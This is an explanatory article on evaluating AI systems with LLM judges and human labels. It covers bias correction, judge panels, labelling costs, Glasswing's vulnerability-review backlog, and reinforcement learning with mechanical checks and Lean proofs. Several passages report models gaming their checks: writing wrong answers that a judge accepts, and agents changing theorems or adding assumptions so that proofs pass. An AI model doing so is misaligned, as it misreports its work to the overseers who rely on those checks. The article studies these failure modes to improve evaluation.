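
Lee and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones. The 95% intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tested the method on people's votes between chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The corrected intervals were reliable but wide, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points for each chatbot's win rate. Because the judge's score alone doesn't show this uncertainty, a report should also give s, a, the number of human labels used to estimate them, and the corrected interval.

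### When the correction fails

The formula is reliable only when s is clearly larger than a. If s were 0.60 and a were 0.50, an error of one point in q would become an error of ten points in θ. With few labels, the formula can also produce an accuracy below 0% or above 100%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this instability by estimating all three quantities together and restricting the judge's error rates to ranges that are plausible given the human labels. This makes the estimates vary less but introduces some bias.

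The formula also assumes that s and a are the same for the labelled answers and the answers the developer wants to score. Suppose a new version of the assistant is no more accurate but writes longer answers, and the judge now accepts 50% of the wrong ones. The assistant's score rises to 87%, and a developer who still uses a = 0.40 would calculate an accuracy of 85% and wrongly report a three-point gain. Training a model to score well with the judge could cause the same problem, because the model may learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts. Where the judge's error rates differ between known groups, such as short and long answers, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately, then combining the results.

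Wrong human labels are harder to detect. Suppose only 78 of 100 answers are right, but the adviser misses four mistakes and accepts 82. A perfect judge would accept 78. Measured against the adviser's labels, it would seem to reject four right answers, giving it a sensitivity of 78/82, or 0.951, and a false-positive rate of 0. The correction would then change the judge's accurate score of 78% to 82%. The formula estimates how often the adviser would accept an answer, which equals the assistant's accuracy only if the adviser is right. When the judge and the adviser disagree, the developer should ask the adviser to recheck the answer before blaming the judge.

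The judge can also change. A 2025 talk that AI Engineer summarizes describes a judge that gave inconsistent verdicts on the same test case after its underlying model changed, because the developers had not used a fixed version. Before moving to a new judge model, a developer can run it on the stored answers and compare its verdicts with the existing labels, which takes none of the adviser's time. The adviser does need to label new answers when there is a new version of the assistant or a new tax year, because the stored answers may no longer resemble the ones the judge will grade. If the adviser's criteria have changed, some of the old labels will also need correcting.

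Husain and Shankar expect judges to need weekly maintenance, but a small random sample is a slow way to detect a change in a judge's performance. Ten answers a week would include about two wrong ones, so collecting 30 wrong answers would take around four months.

### Comparing versions with few labels

If the developer can label a fresh random sample each time, prediction-powered inference gives a more precise correction. It subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample from the judge's score on everything else. In the tax example, the judge accepts 85 of the 100 labelled answers and the adviser accepts 82, so the developer subtracts three percentage points.

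Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller variance in large samples than the formula based on s and a. With 100 random labels and 10,000 judged conversations, the standard error for the tax assistant would be about 3.4 points, compared with 5.3 using the formula. Using the adviser's labels alone would give 3.8 points, so a judge this lenient saves very little labelling.

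The disadvantage of subtracting a fixed difference is that the labels go out of date more easily. If accuracy rises to 89%, the judge's score is also 89%, and subtracting the old three points gives 86%. The formula based on s and a still gives 89%, provided the judge's error rates have not changed, so it is the better choice when a team must reuse old labels on a system whose accuracy may have changed.

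Arawjo (2026, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*) built prediction-powered inference into evalstats, a free software package for small evaluations. Arawjo recommends labelling at least 30 randomly chosen answers for each version under comparison, and the package will not apply the correction with fewer than 15. The developer also cannot use these answers to tune the judge, and even rewording a prompt after glancing at a few disagreements counts as tuning.

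Arawjo demonstrates the need for a correction with 860 essays by students learning English. Six automatic judges from six providers scored each essay, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On 30 random essays from each of four topics, the averages agreed with trained human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement". A standard test on the judges' scores then showed a significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.00019). But the human raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly been too generous to one topic. Correcting their scores raised the p-value to 0.31.

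Higher agreement would not necessarily have prevented this. In simulations with biased judges and a five-point scale, false findings were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a judge this consistent adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks like a real effect. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the risk fell as kappa rose, but in one case a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings 37% of the time, when the test should have allowed only 5%. Unbiased judges did not cause extra false findings, but a developer cannot tell from a high kappa whether a judge is unbiased.

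A judge that matches the adviser on all 30 answers in a sample could still be wrong on almost 10% of all answers. Prediction-powered inference would treat that judge as perfect, so Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements for each version, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

### Panels of judges

Averaging six judges did not remove the bias in the essay scores, because the judges shared it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli took the majority answer as correct.

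If the judges had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual figure was 72.0%, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five judges would be worth 1.95, and no number of similar judges could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

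Choosing models from different companies did not help much. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel was worth 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

Some of these questions have no clear answer, so judges that disagreed with most people may have been making reasonable choices. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth 1.99 on a separate test in which judges chose between two answers, one of which was known to be better. All these tasks involved picking from a short list, and Kohli cautions that the overlap between judges' errors may differ for open-ended writing or code. A team needs human labels to find out which judge is best.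 Without them, a panel may still be safer than a judge picked at random, since earlier work found that panels beat the average judge.

The number of labelled answers also limits how a team can combine the judges' verdicts. Seven pass-or-fail judges can produce 128 different patterns of votes, and 100 labelled answers are too few to learn what each pattern means. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared simple methods, such as averaging or weighting the judges, with a full table of patterns. The simple methods had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 11 of them. The full table did better on artificial data in which the right answer depended on a particular combination of six judges, once there were enough labels to fill the table.

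A developer who wants to use a panel for the tax assistant can treat the panel's majority vote as a single judge's verdict, measure s and a for that vote on the test set, and compare them with the best member's values. Giving the judges different information would also help, because nine judges that all lack this year's guidance could unanimously accept the 12,000 threshold.

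## How much to review, and what it costs

Every method of checking a judge or comparing two versions of a system needs human labels. The number depends mostly on whether a team wants to measure how often the system is right or catch every wrong output. A sample is enough to measure accuracy, but catching every error can require checking every output.

### Labels needed for a given precision

Suppose the developer expects about 80% of the tax assistant's answers to be right and can accept a standard error of 2 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points either way. If p is the share of right answers, the number of random answers to grade is

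p(1 − p) / (standard error)².

Here that is 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.02², or 400.

| Expected accuracy | Labels for a standard error of 4 points | 2 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 156 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 80% | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 56 | 225 | 900 |
| 95% | 30 | 119 | 475 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. A developer who can't guess the accuracy can plan for 50%, which requires the most labels, or grade 100 answers first and work out how many more are needed.

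The number of conversations does not appear in the formula. A random sample of 400 measures accuracy almost equally well for a service with 50,000 conversations a month and one with 5 million. But the developer needs a separate sample for each group they want to report on, so measuring accuracy on five kinds of tax question to within 2 points each could take 2,000 labels.

More labels also don't correct a reviewer's mistakes. If 18% of answers are bad and the adviser wrongly accepts a fifth of them, the measured accuracy will be 3.6 percentage points too high. At 400 labels, this error is nearly twice the standard error, so a second opinion on doubtful cases would be a better use of money than another 400 labels.

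### From labels to hours and pay

At 25 ratings an hour, the pace in a Google DeepMind rating study, three ratings on each of 10,000 outputs take 1,200 hours. That would make sense for a team that needed a verdict on every output, for example to train a model. A team that only needed to measure accuracy to within 2 points could collect three ratings on each of 400 outputs in 48 hours.

Longer outputs take far more time to review. For a benchmark of business decisions, 47 experts wrote 413 questions and graded the answers of six models (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, *EuroExec*, 2026). The answers averaged about 7,500 words. For each question, an expert scored the six answers on five qualities, marked them against the question's checklist, and ranked them, which took about five hours. Two experts graded every answer, so grading took more than 4,000 hours in total.

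The table compares this with the Google DeepMind pace and with two tasks from earlier sections: choosing between long answers, which CH-Wang and colleagues timed, and labelling steps in the pilot for *LSR-Ben*.

| Task | Minutes per item | Hours for 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at 25 an hour | 2.4 | 16 |
| Choosing between two long answers | 7 | 47 |
| Labelling the steps of a solution | 10 | 67 |
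| Grading a 7,500-word answer | 50 | 333 |

Annotators in the *LSR-Ben* pilot earned $12 an hour. At that rate, 1,200 hours of rating would cost $14,400. The same hours from a specialist who charged $120 an hour would cost $144,000. Arnal and colleagues paid their experts a fixed monthly stipend rather than by the item or the hour. They based it on published pay for early-career professionals in each expert's country. The experts worked part-time and remotely, chose their own hours and could leave at any time.

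How reviewers are paid probably affects label quality. A reviewer who earns $2 per item can double their hourly pay by reading twice as fast, so they have more reason to skim a 7,500-word answer than a reviewer on a stipend. A team that pays by the item could check for skimming by planting known mistakes, as it might when testing a review tool.

Arnal and colleagues graded more questions than they needed to rank the models. When they drew smaller random samples from their results, the median sample of 100 questions was enough to separate every model from the next in the ranking at p < 0.01, though an unlucky sample could still have left two models tied. They describe 150 questions as more than enough, and stopping there would have saved about 2,600 hours. A team can avoid much of this waste by grading in batches, provided it decides in advance when to stop. If it checks after every batch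 and stops as soon as a difference looks significant, it will report too many false differences.

The checklists may also have saved labour. Two experts' scores correlated at only 0.29 when they rated the five general qualities, compared with 0.52 when they scored the share of checklist items that an answer met. By a standard formula for averaging raters, nearly three experts would have to give general scores to match the consistency of one expert using the checklist. Somebody has to write the checklist, but reviewers can reuse it for every later answer to the same question.

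Grading a new model on all 413 questions would take roughly another 690 hours. Arnal and colleagues also warn that extending the benchmark becomes harder as they lose access to the original experts. New experts might be stricter or more lenient, and the team would have to regrade some old answers to find out.

### What a judge can add to a set of labels

A judge can stretch a limited number of labels through prediction-powered inference, which the previous section described as subtracting the judge's average error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse a more flexible version of the method. It starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it:

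estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers).

The term in brackets shows whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard. Suppose the adviser accepts 85 of 100 random answers. The judge accepts 88 of the same 100 but 85% of 10,000 others, which suggests that the sample was slightly too easy. The weight λ sets how much of this 3-point difference to subtract from the adviser's 85%. Setting λ to 1 gives the method from the previous section, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out.

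The best value of the weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the adviser's. With many unlabelled answers, it is the covariance of the two sets of verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's. For the tax judge, which accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the best weight is about 0.63, so the estimate falls from 85% to about 83%. The developer has to estimate λ from the same labels, which adds some uncertainty when there are few of them.

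If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, the best weight multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². Then n labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) labels alone. For the tax judge, ρ² is about 0.35, so 100 labels give the precision of about 154. Running the judge on millions more conversations would not raise that figure.

### Why the saving is usually less than half

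Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the answers of the model it grades, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. The theorem assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, that people label a random sample, and that the developer wants an estimate with no systematic error.

When verdicts are pass-or-fail, the proof starts with three unknowns: the model's accuracy, the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. Even unlimited verdicts from the judge show only how often it accepts an answer, which gives one equation for three unknowns, so the remaining information has to come from human labels. Dorner and colleagues used the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result in statistics, to find the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate could have. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight achieves this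 minimum, so no other unbiased correction can beat a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²).

They then showed that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the judge gives 95 correct verdicts. The judge is most useful if it catches all five wrong answers and makes its five mistakes by rejecting right ones. All 90 answers it accepts are then right, as are five of the ten it rejects. The variance that remains once the judge's verdict is known is 0.10 × 0.25, or 0.025. Without a judge, it is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. The ratio is 1.9, so each label used with the judge is as informative as 1.9 labels without it. As both accuracies approach 100%, the ratio approaches 2.

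To show that no other pattern of mistakes gives a stronger correlation, Dorner and colleagues held the two accuracies fixed and varied how the judge's mistakes divide between right and wrong answers. The correlation is strongest at one of two extremes, where the judge either rejects every wrong answer, as in the example, or accepts every wrong answer. In the second case, ρ² is at most 1/9.

The second extreme can arise when the judge grades by answering each question itself and comparing answers. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model gets everything right that the judge does, plus some more. The judge then accepts all of the model's wrong answers, because it makes the same mistakes, and marks the model down only for correct answers that the judge itself got wrong. If the judge grades two such models, the more accurate one gets the lower score.

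Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on real results from models available in 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It was below two even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between chatbots' answers and experts provided the labels, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped slightly. These were the best factors any method could achieve, and real savings would be smaller.

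A more accurate judge can reduce the number of labels needed further. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, it can cut the labels needed by at most a factor of 2/ε. A tenfold reduction therefore requires a judge that makes no more than a fifth as many mistakes as the model. The tax judge is wrong on 11% of answers and the assistant on 18%, so the limit is about 3.2, but the actual factor is only 1.5.

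Automatic judges are therefore most promising for tasks where checking is much easier than doing. For example, a judge given this year's tax guidance has an easier job than an assistant that must first find the right page. Automatic judges are also promising when developers want to measure a cheap, weak model, which a much stronger one can judge well. The limit applies to human raters too. If general raters paid $12 an hour are less accurate than the model they grade, their ratings can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

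### Using the model's own confidence

A developer can also use fewer labels by choosing which outputs to grade. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked models to state a confidence from 1 to 100 with each answer. They used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and 1,000 from MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images.

On MMMU-Pro, each of the eight models' average stated confidence exceeded its accuracy, in one case by 59.6 points. Confident answers were still right more often than unconfident ones, which is all the method requires. The developer groups answers by stated confidence, grades a random sample from each group, and averages the groups' accuracies, weighted by group size.

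Choi and colleagues simulated 5,000 audits of GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly. Grading 200 random answers would give a typical error of about 2.8 points. Grouping the answers by confidence and dividing the 200 labels in proportion to group size lowered the error to 2.46 points, so this method needed roughly a fifth fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. Giving every group the same number of labels raised the error to 4.56 points, about what 75 random labels would give, because most of the labels went to small groups that barely affected the total.

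Suppose 90% of the tax assistant's answers are high-confidence, and 86% of those are right. The other 10% are low-confidence, and 46% of those are right. The adviser can grade 100 answers.

| How the adviser spreads 100 labels | Standard error | Wrong answers found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.8 points | 18 |
| 90 confident answers, 10 unsure | 3.6 points | 18 |
| 50 confident answers, 50 unsure | 4.5 points | 34 |

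Of the three, the equal split is the worst for measuring accuracy but the best for error analysis, because it finds nearly twice as many failures. A team that wants both can label a proportional sample first, then read extra uncertain answers and leave them out of the accuracy figure.

If the confidence groups differ greatly in how mixed their answers are, the ideal plan gives more labels to the large, mixed groups. In the GPT-5.5 simulation, this plan reduced the error only from 2.46 to 2.41 points, even though the researchers used the correct answers to calculate it. A developer would have to estimate the plan from a pilot sample, which hardly seems worth the effort for such a small gain.

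### When checking the judge costs more than it saves

Choi and colleagues also tested whether a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. Eight models each judged the other seven, giving 56 pairs per benchmark and about 470,000 verdicts in total. The judge was given the question, the options and the chosen answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers then compared two ways of reaching the same precision. In the first, people grade the model's answers directly. In the second, people label answers to measure the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the developer uses the formula from the previous section to correct the judge's score.

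Using a judge reduced the number of human labels needed in six of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro. Even an accurate judge did not always reduce the number of labels. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 84% of its verdicts about GPT-5.5, but checking it would have taken four times as many human labels as grading GPT-5.5 directly. The largest reduction came when GPT-5.5 judged Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Grading Llama directly needed 1.45 times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5's verdicts.

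Even these results overstate the judges' value, because they assume that verdicts are free and unlimited and that right and wrong answers are readily available to label. When the researchers added the price of running the judge in October 2026, the judge broke even in the six pairs when a human label cost $0.09, $0.34, $0.75, $0.80, $4.33 and $21.55. At the $2 per label that annotators earned in the *LSR-Ben* pilot, the judge would be worth using in four of them. An expert who needed 50 minutes per answer would probably cost enough to justify using it in all six. In the other 50 pairs, the judge would not be cheaper at any price for human labels.

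The result depends on the correction formula as well as the judges. With this formula, the tax judge would need 1.6 times as many labels as direct grading, but with prediction-powered inference it saves about 35%. Some of the 50 losing pairs might also have shown a saving with that method. Choi and colleagues did not count the formula's advantage when a team reuses old labels. They also tested only multiple-choice questions and gave the judges no source material that would make checking easier than answering.

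For the tax assistant, suppose the adviser labels 50 right and 50 wrong answers and the judge then grades 5,000. The corrected accuracy has a standard error of 5.2 points. If the adviser instead grades 100 random answers without a judge, the standard error is 3.8 points. This comparison understates the advantage of direct grading, because only 18% of answers are wrong and the adviser would have to read about 278 to find 50 wrong ones.

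| Use of the adviser's time | Answers read | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 100 random answers | 100 | 3.8 points |
| The same, plus prediction-powered inference | 100 | 3.1 points |
| Correct the judge's score with 50 right and 50 wrong answers | about 278 | 5.2 points |
| Correct the judge's score with all 278 labels | 278 | 3.3 points |
| Grade 278 random answers | 278 | 2.3 points |
| The same, plus prediction-powered inference | 278 | 1.9 points |

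In every row that uses a judge, the judge grades 5,000 answers. If the adviser has already read 278 random answers, the developer should average those verdicts directly or use them in prediction-powered inference. Discarding 178 of them to get a balanced set of 100 is the worst option in the table.

### What judges still offer

A judge can be useful even if it saves few labels, because it grades every output within minutes. Suppose a faulty update lowers the tax assistant's accuracy from 82% to 75%. The share of answers the judge accepts would fall from about 85% to 81%. With about 1,600 conversations a day, that fall is more than four times the standard error of the daily share, so the developer would see it the next morning. The adviser would have to grade about 250 new answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in accuracy.

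After a warning, the adviser would need to read some of the answers to find out what had changed. The users might be asking harder questions, or the judge's own model might have changed. The answers the judge rejected are a good place to start, since about 72% of them are wrong, compared with 18% of all answers.

Judges can also rank models correctly when their scores are off. Arnal and colleagues had DeepSeek V4-Pro repeat all the experts' grading. It ranked the six models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences. On a five-point scale, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.82 for the judge and 1.10 for the experts. Arnal and colleagues conclude that judges are no substitute for people on such tasks, which is fair for a team that needs to know how good a model is. A team that only wanted to pick the best of the six would have made the same choice using the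 judge, for a tiny fraction of the cost, although nobody could have known this without the human grades.

An automatic judge is least able to replace human review when every mistake matters. With 50,000 conversations a month, the tax judge would reject about 7,450 answers, which would take a reviewer nearly 300 hours to read at 25 an hour. It would also accept about 3,600 wrong answers. Unlike the time needed to measure accuracy, the time needed to read rejected answers grows in proportion to the number of outputs.

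### When production outruns review

Software security has a backlog of this kind. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected organizations access to its strongest models for finding software flaws. Anthropic also uses the models to search open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to each project's maintainers. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on a public dashboard as of 2 November 2026.

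| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a released version | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without the firms' check. For the others, one of six firms reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) puts the company's manual reviews at about 6,000 over six months. At that pace, reviewing the 31,590 candidates that the firms had not reviewed by November would take more than two and a half years, even if the models found nothing new.

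Fixing the flaws takes even longer. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck analysed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 that maintainers had received but not fixed. Anthropic counts 629 fixes, but only 217 of them have the status "fixed" in the ledger, as *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains. Anthropic's number is the better estimate because it includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. By either count, maintainers had not yet fixed most of the reported flaws.

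The gap is also widening. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the models added 11,813 findings between 8 September and 2 November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws, but the totals come from Anthropic. Fixes normally lag behind reports, so some of the recent findings will be fixed later.

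Delaying review creates more work. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw. Reviewers then spend time on a flaw that has already been fixed.

Anthropic has responded partly by letting maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. This shifts the review to people who may have even less time for it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. These figures are not directly comparable, because curl is one unusually well-studied project and the firms count a flaw as real even if it is a duplicate or the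 maintainer has no plans to fix it. Even so, the 94.2% is weak evidence about the 83% of candidates that the firms never saw.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws, and checks each one and prepares reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. By Cornelißen's own figures, the service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, though a small set of reports is easier to follow up. The checking also limits how many flaws the service can report, so it avoids overloading maintainers by finding and reporting fewer.

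## When the loop can run without people

The Glasswing backlog grew because people check findings more slowly than models produce them. Cornelißen's answer is to produce fewer findings. Another is to stop relying on people to check them. The argument for this is that people are slow and expensive, their labels are noisy, models now produce work that few experts can check, and many tasks have mechanical checks that are faster and more consistent than any reviewer.

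Grading every attempt in training would take people too long. The reinforcement learning that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA used 24,000 runs per task, and a person rating 25 runs an hour would need 960 hours to grade them all once. But a few hundred labels are enough to test whether the finished model is better, so grading time is a poor reason to leave people out of the final test.

Random labeling errors do less damage than consistent ones. Suppose a reviewer gives the wrong verdict on 20% of attempts at random. Correct attempts then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The gap is 0.6 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. But if a grader always accepts last year's tax threshold, training will reward the outdated figure every time. Language models used as judges also make consistent mistakes, and Kohli found that judges from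 different companies share many of them. Random error is therefore a good reason to replace a reviewer with a mechanical check, but a weak reason to replace one with a language model judge.

### Training on a mechanical check

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five areas where software can check correctness: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with a database to consult, and games. Group relative policy optimization, the training method from the algebra example, works the same way in each. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each one, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

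The full formula, which Yang and colleagues give, also includes two limits that keep the model from changing too fast. The software stops encouraging a change once a piece of text has become, say, 20% more probable in a good attempt or 20% less probable in a bad one. It also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model.

An older method, proximal policy optimization, usually trains a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict how much reward to expect. Comparing attempts with each other removes the need for that network, which saves a lot of memory. DeepSeek-R1 made this approach widely known in early 2025, mainly through mathematics and code. Developers have since applied it to formal proofs and longer agent tasks.

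The method gives every part of an attempt the same score, so it reinforces faulty steps in a successful attempt along with the good ones. Over many problems, faulty steps should lead to failure more often than sound ones, so most of these scoring errors should cancel out.

The problems must also be suitably difficult, because the model learns nothing when all its attempts fail or all succeed. If the model solves a problem with probability p, eight attempts will include both a success and a failure with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

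| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Chance that eight attempts give the model something to learn from |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 25% | 90% |
| 10% or 90% | 57% |
| 1% or 99% | 8% |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% |

More attempts help with hard problems. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of producing at least one success. But as the model improves, its existing problems become too easy, and a person or another model has to supply harder ones.

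Partial credit is another way to get a signal from hard problems, but it makes the results harder to interpret. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes training a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a verifier that checks whether a program meets its specification. The model made eight attempts per prompt and earned some credit for programs that built but failed verification. The average reward rose quickly, but if building alone earned half a point, a model could gain half a point on average without producing any verified programs. The paper therefore says that the rising reward does not show that the model became better at verification. Counting verified programs on new problems would show whether it did.

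Without people, models seem to improve most where the checks on their work are strongest. Chen and colleagues rank the signals in their survey from proof checkers at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom, and report that demonstrated gains follow roughly the same order. Without outside feedback, models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and can make it worse, so almost all the newer systems in the survey that critique their own output use an external signal, such as the result of running code. The link between stronger checks and larger gains is a pattern in published papers, many of them only months old, but it fits the way the training method works, since averaging over a group of attempts does not help if the check cannot distinguish right ones from wrong ones.

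### Proofs that nobody has understood yet

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating a standard approximation is intractable. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the proof came with a version for the proof checker Lean, and that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs in the release. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI and said its construction was completely new.

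This is the best case for a closed loop, because few experts could have checked the proof but a program could. Lean represents the statement and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. The proof does not have to be readable or short. If a training loop had to wait for an expert's approval, a proof like this would earn no reward until someone had understood it.

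Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, describes checking Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which no person could have read in a reasonable time. The author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

Lean probably also catches mistakes that remain in written proofs. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. That is a small share of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, but a sign error is the sort of mistake that a proof checker finds. However, Lean's developers reported a kernel bug in August 2026 that could have let Lean accept an invalid proof. In practice, problems more often come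 from the statement that Lean is asked to check.

### Checking that the statement is the right one

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem using the standard theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum. A model could plausibly translate this theorem into Lean in three ways.

| Translation | What it states | What happens |
|---|---|---|
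| Faithful | On any non-empty compact set, some point x has f(x) ≥ f(y) for every point y | Lean can verify a proof of the theorem |
| Missing condition | The same, but for any compact set, including the empty one | The statement is false, so no proof will pass |
| Reversed order | For every point y, some point x has f(x) ≥ f(y) | The statement is trivially true, because x can be y itself |

The false version would probably be detected, since every attempt to prove it would fail. The trivial version is more dangerous because its proof passes immediately. A closed loop that let the model write its own statements and rewarded only successful proofs would favour mistakes that make theorems easier to prove.

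In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often translations go wrong. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as valid code, but only 57.7% were also accepted as faithful by both of two judges. Human reviewers read all 67 translations that compiled but that at least one judge rejected, and confirmed 54 as real errors. Feedback from Lean produced most of the agent's gain in valid code, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that weren't faithful. To fix the errors Lean reported, the agent sometimes changed the theorem.

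Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, single attempts by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed on 83% of the statements, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. A closer review by two newer models classified only four of the 54 rejected translations as errors, so the older judge was usually wrong when it rejected a translation by one of these models. A developer who kept training against its verdicts would mostly teach the model to satisfy the judge's mistakes.

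Research papers are harder to translate than textbook statements because they rely on long chains of definitions and leave some assumptions unstated. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents turn 20 papers on mathematical optimization into Lean code. Every project compiled with complete proofs. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, with two experts checking each paper. They found that 21 of 494 statements (4%) did not match, affecting seven of the 20 papers. A separate agent had approved the statements before the proofs were written, but the system could add an assumption when repeated attempts at a proof failed. In one case, it assumed key facts that the proof should have derived.

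People can check a theorem's statement even when they could never check its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes about two lines to state in Lean. The Xena blog gives a version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this quickly. Other statements take much longer to check. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions.

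Someone also has to check that the formal statement is the paper's main result. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture.

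Lean also does not check the written proof next to the code. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, but the written proof was still wrong. A developer who trained a model on written proofs because their Lean versions passed would be teaching it some bad arguments.

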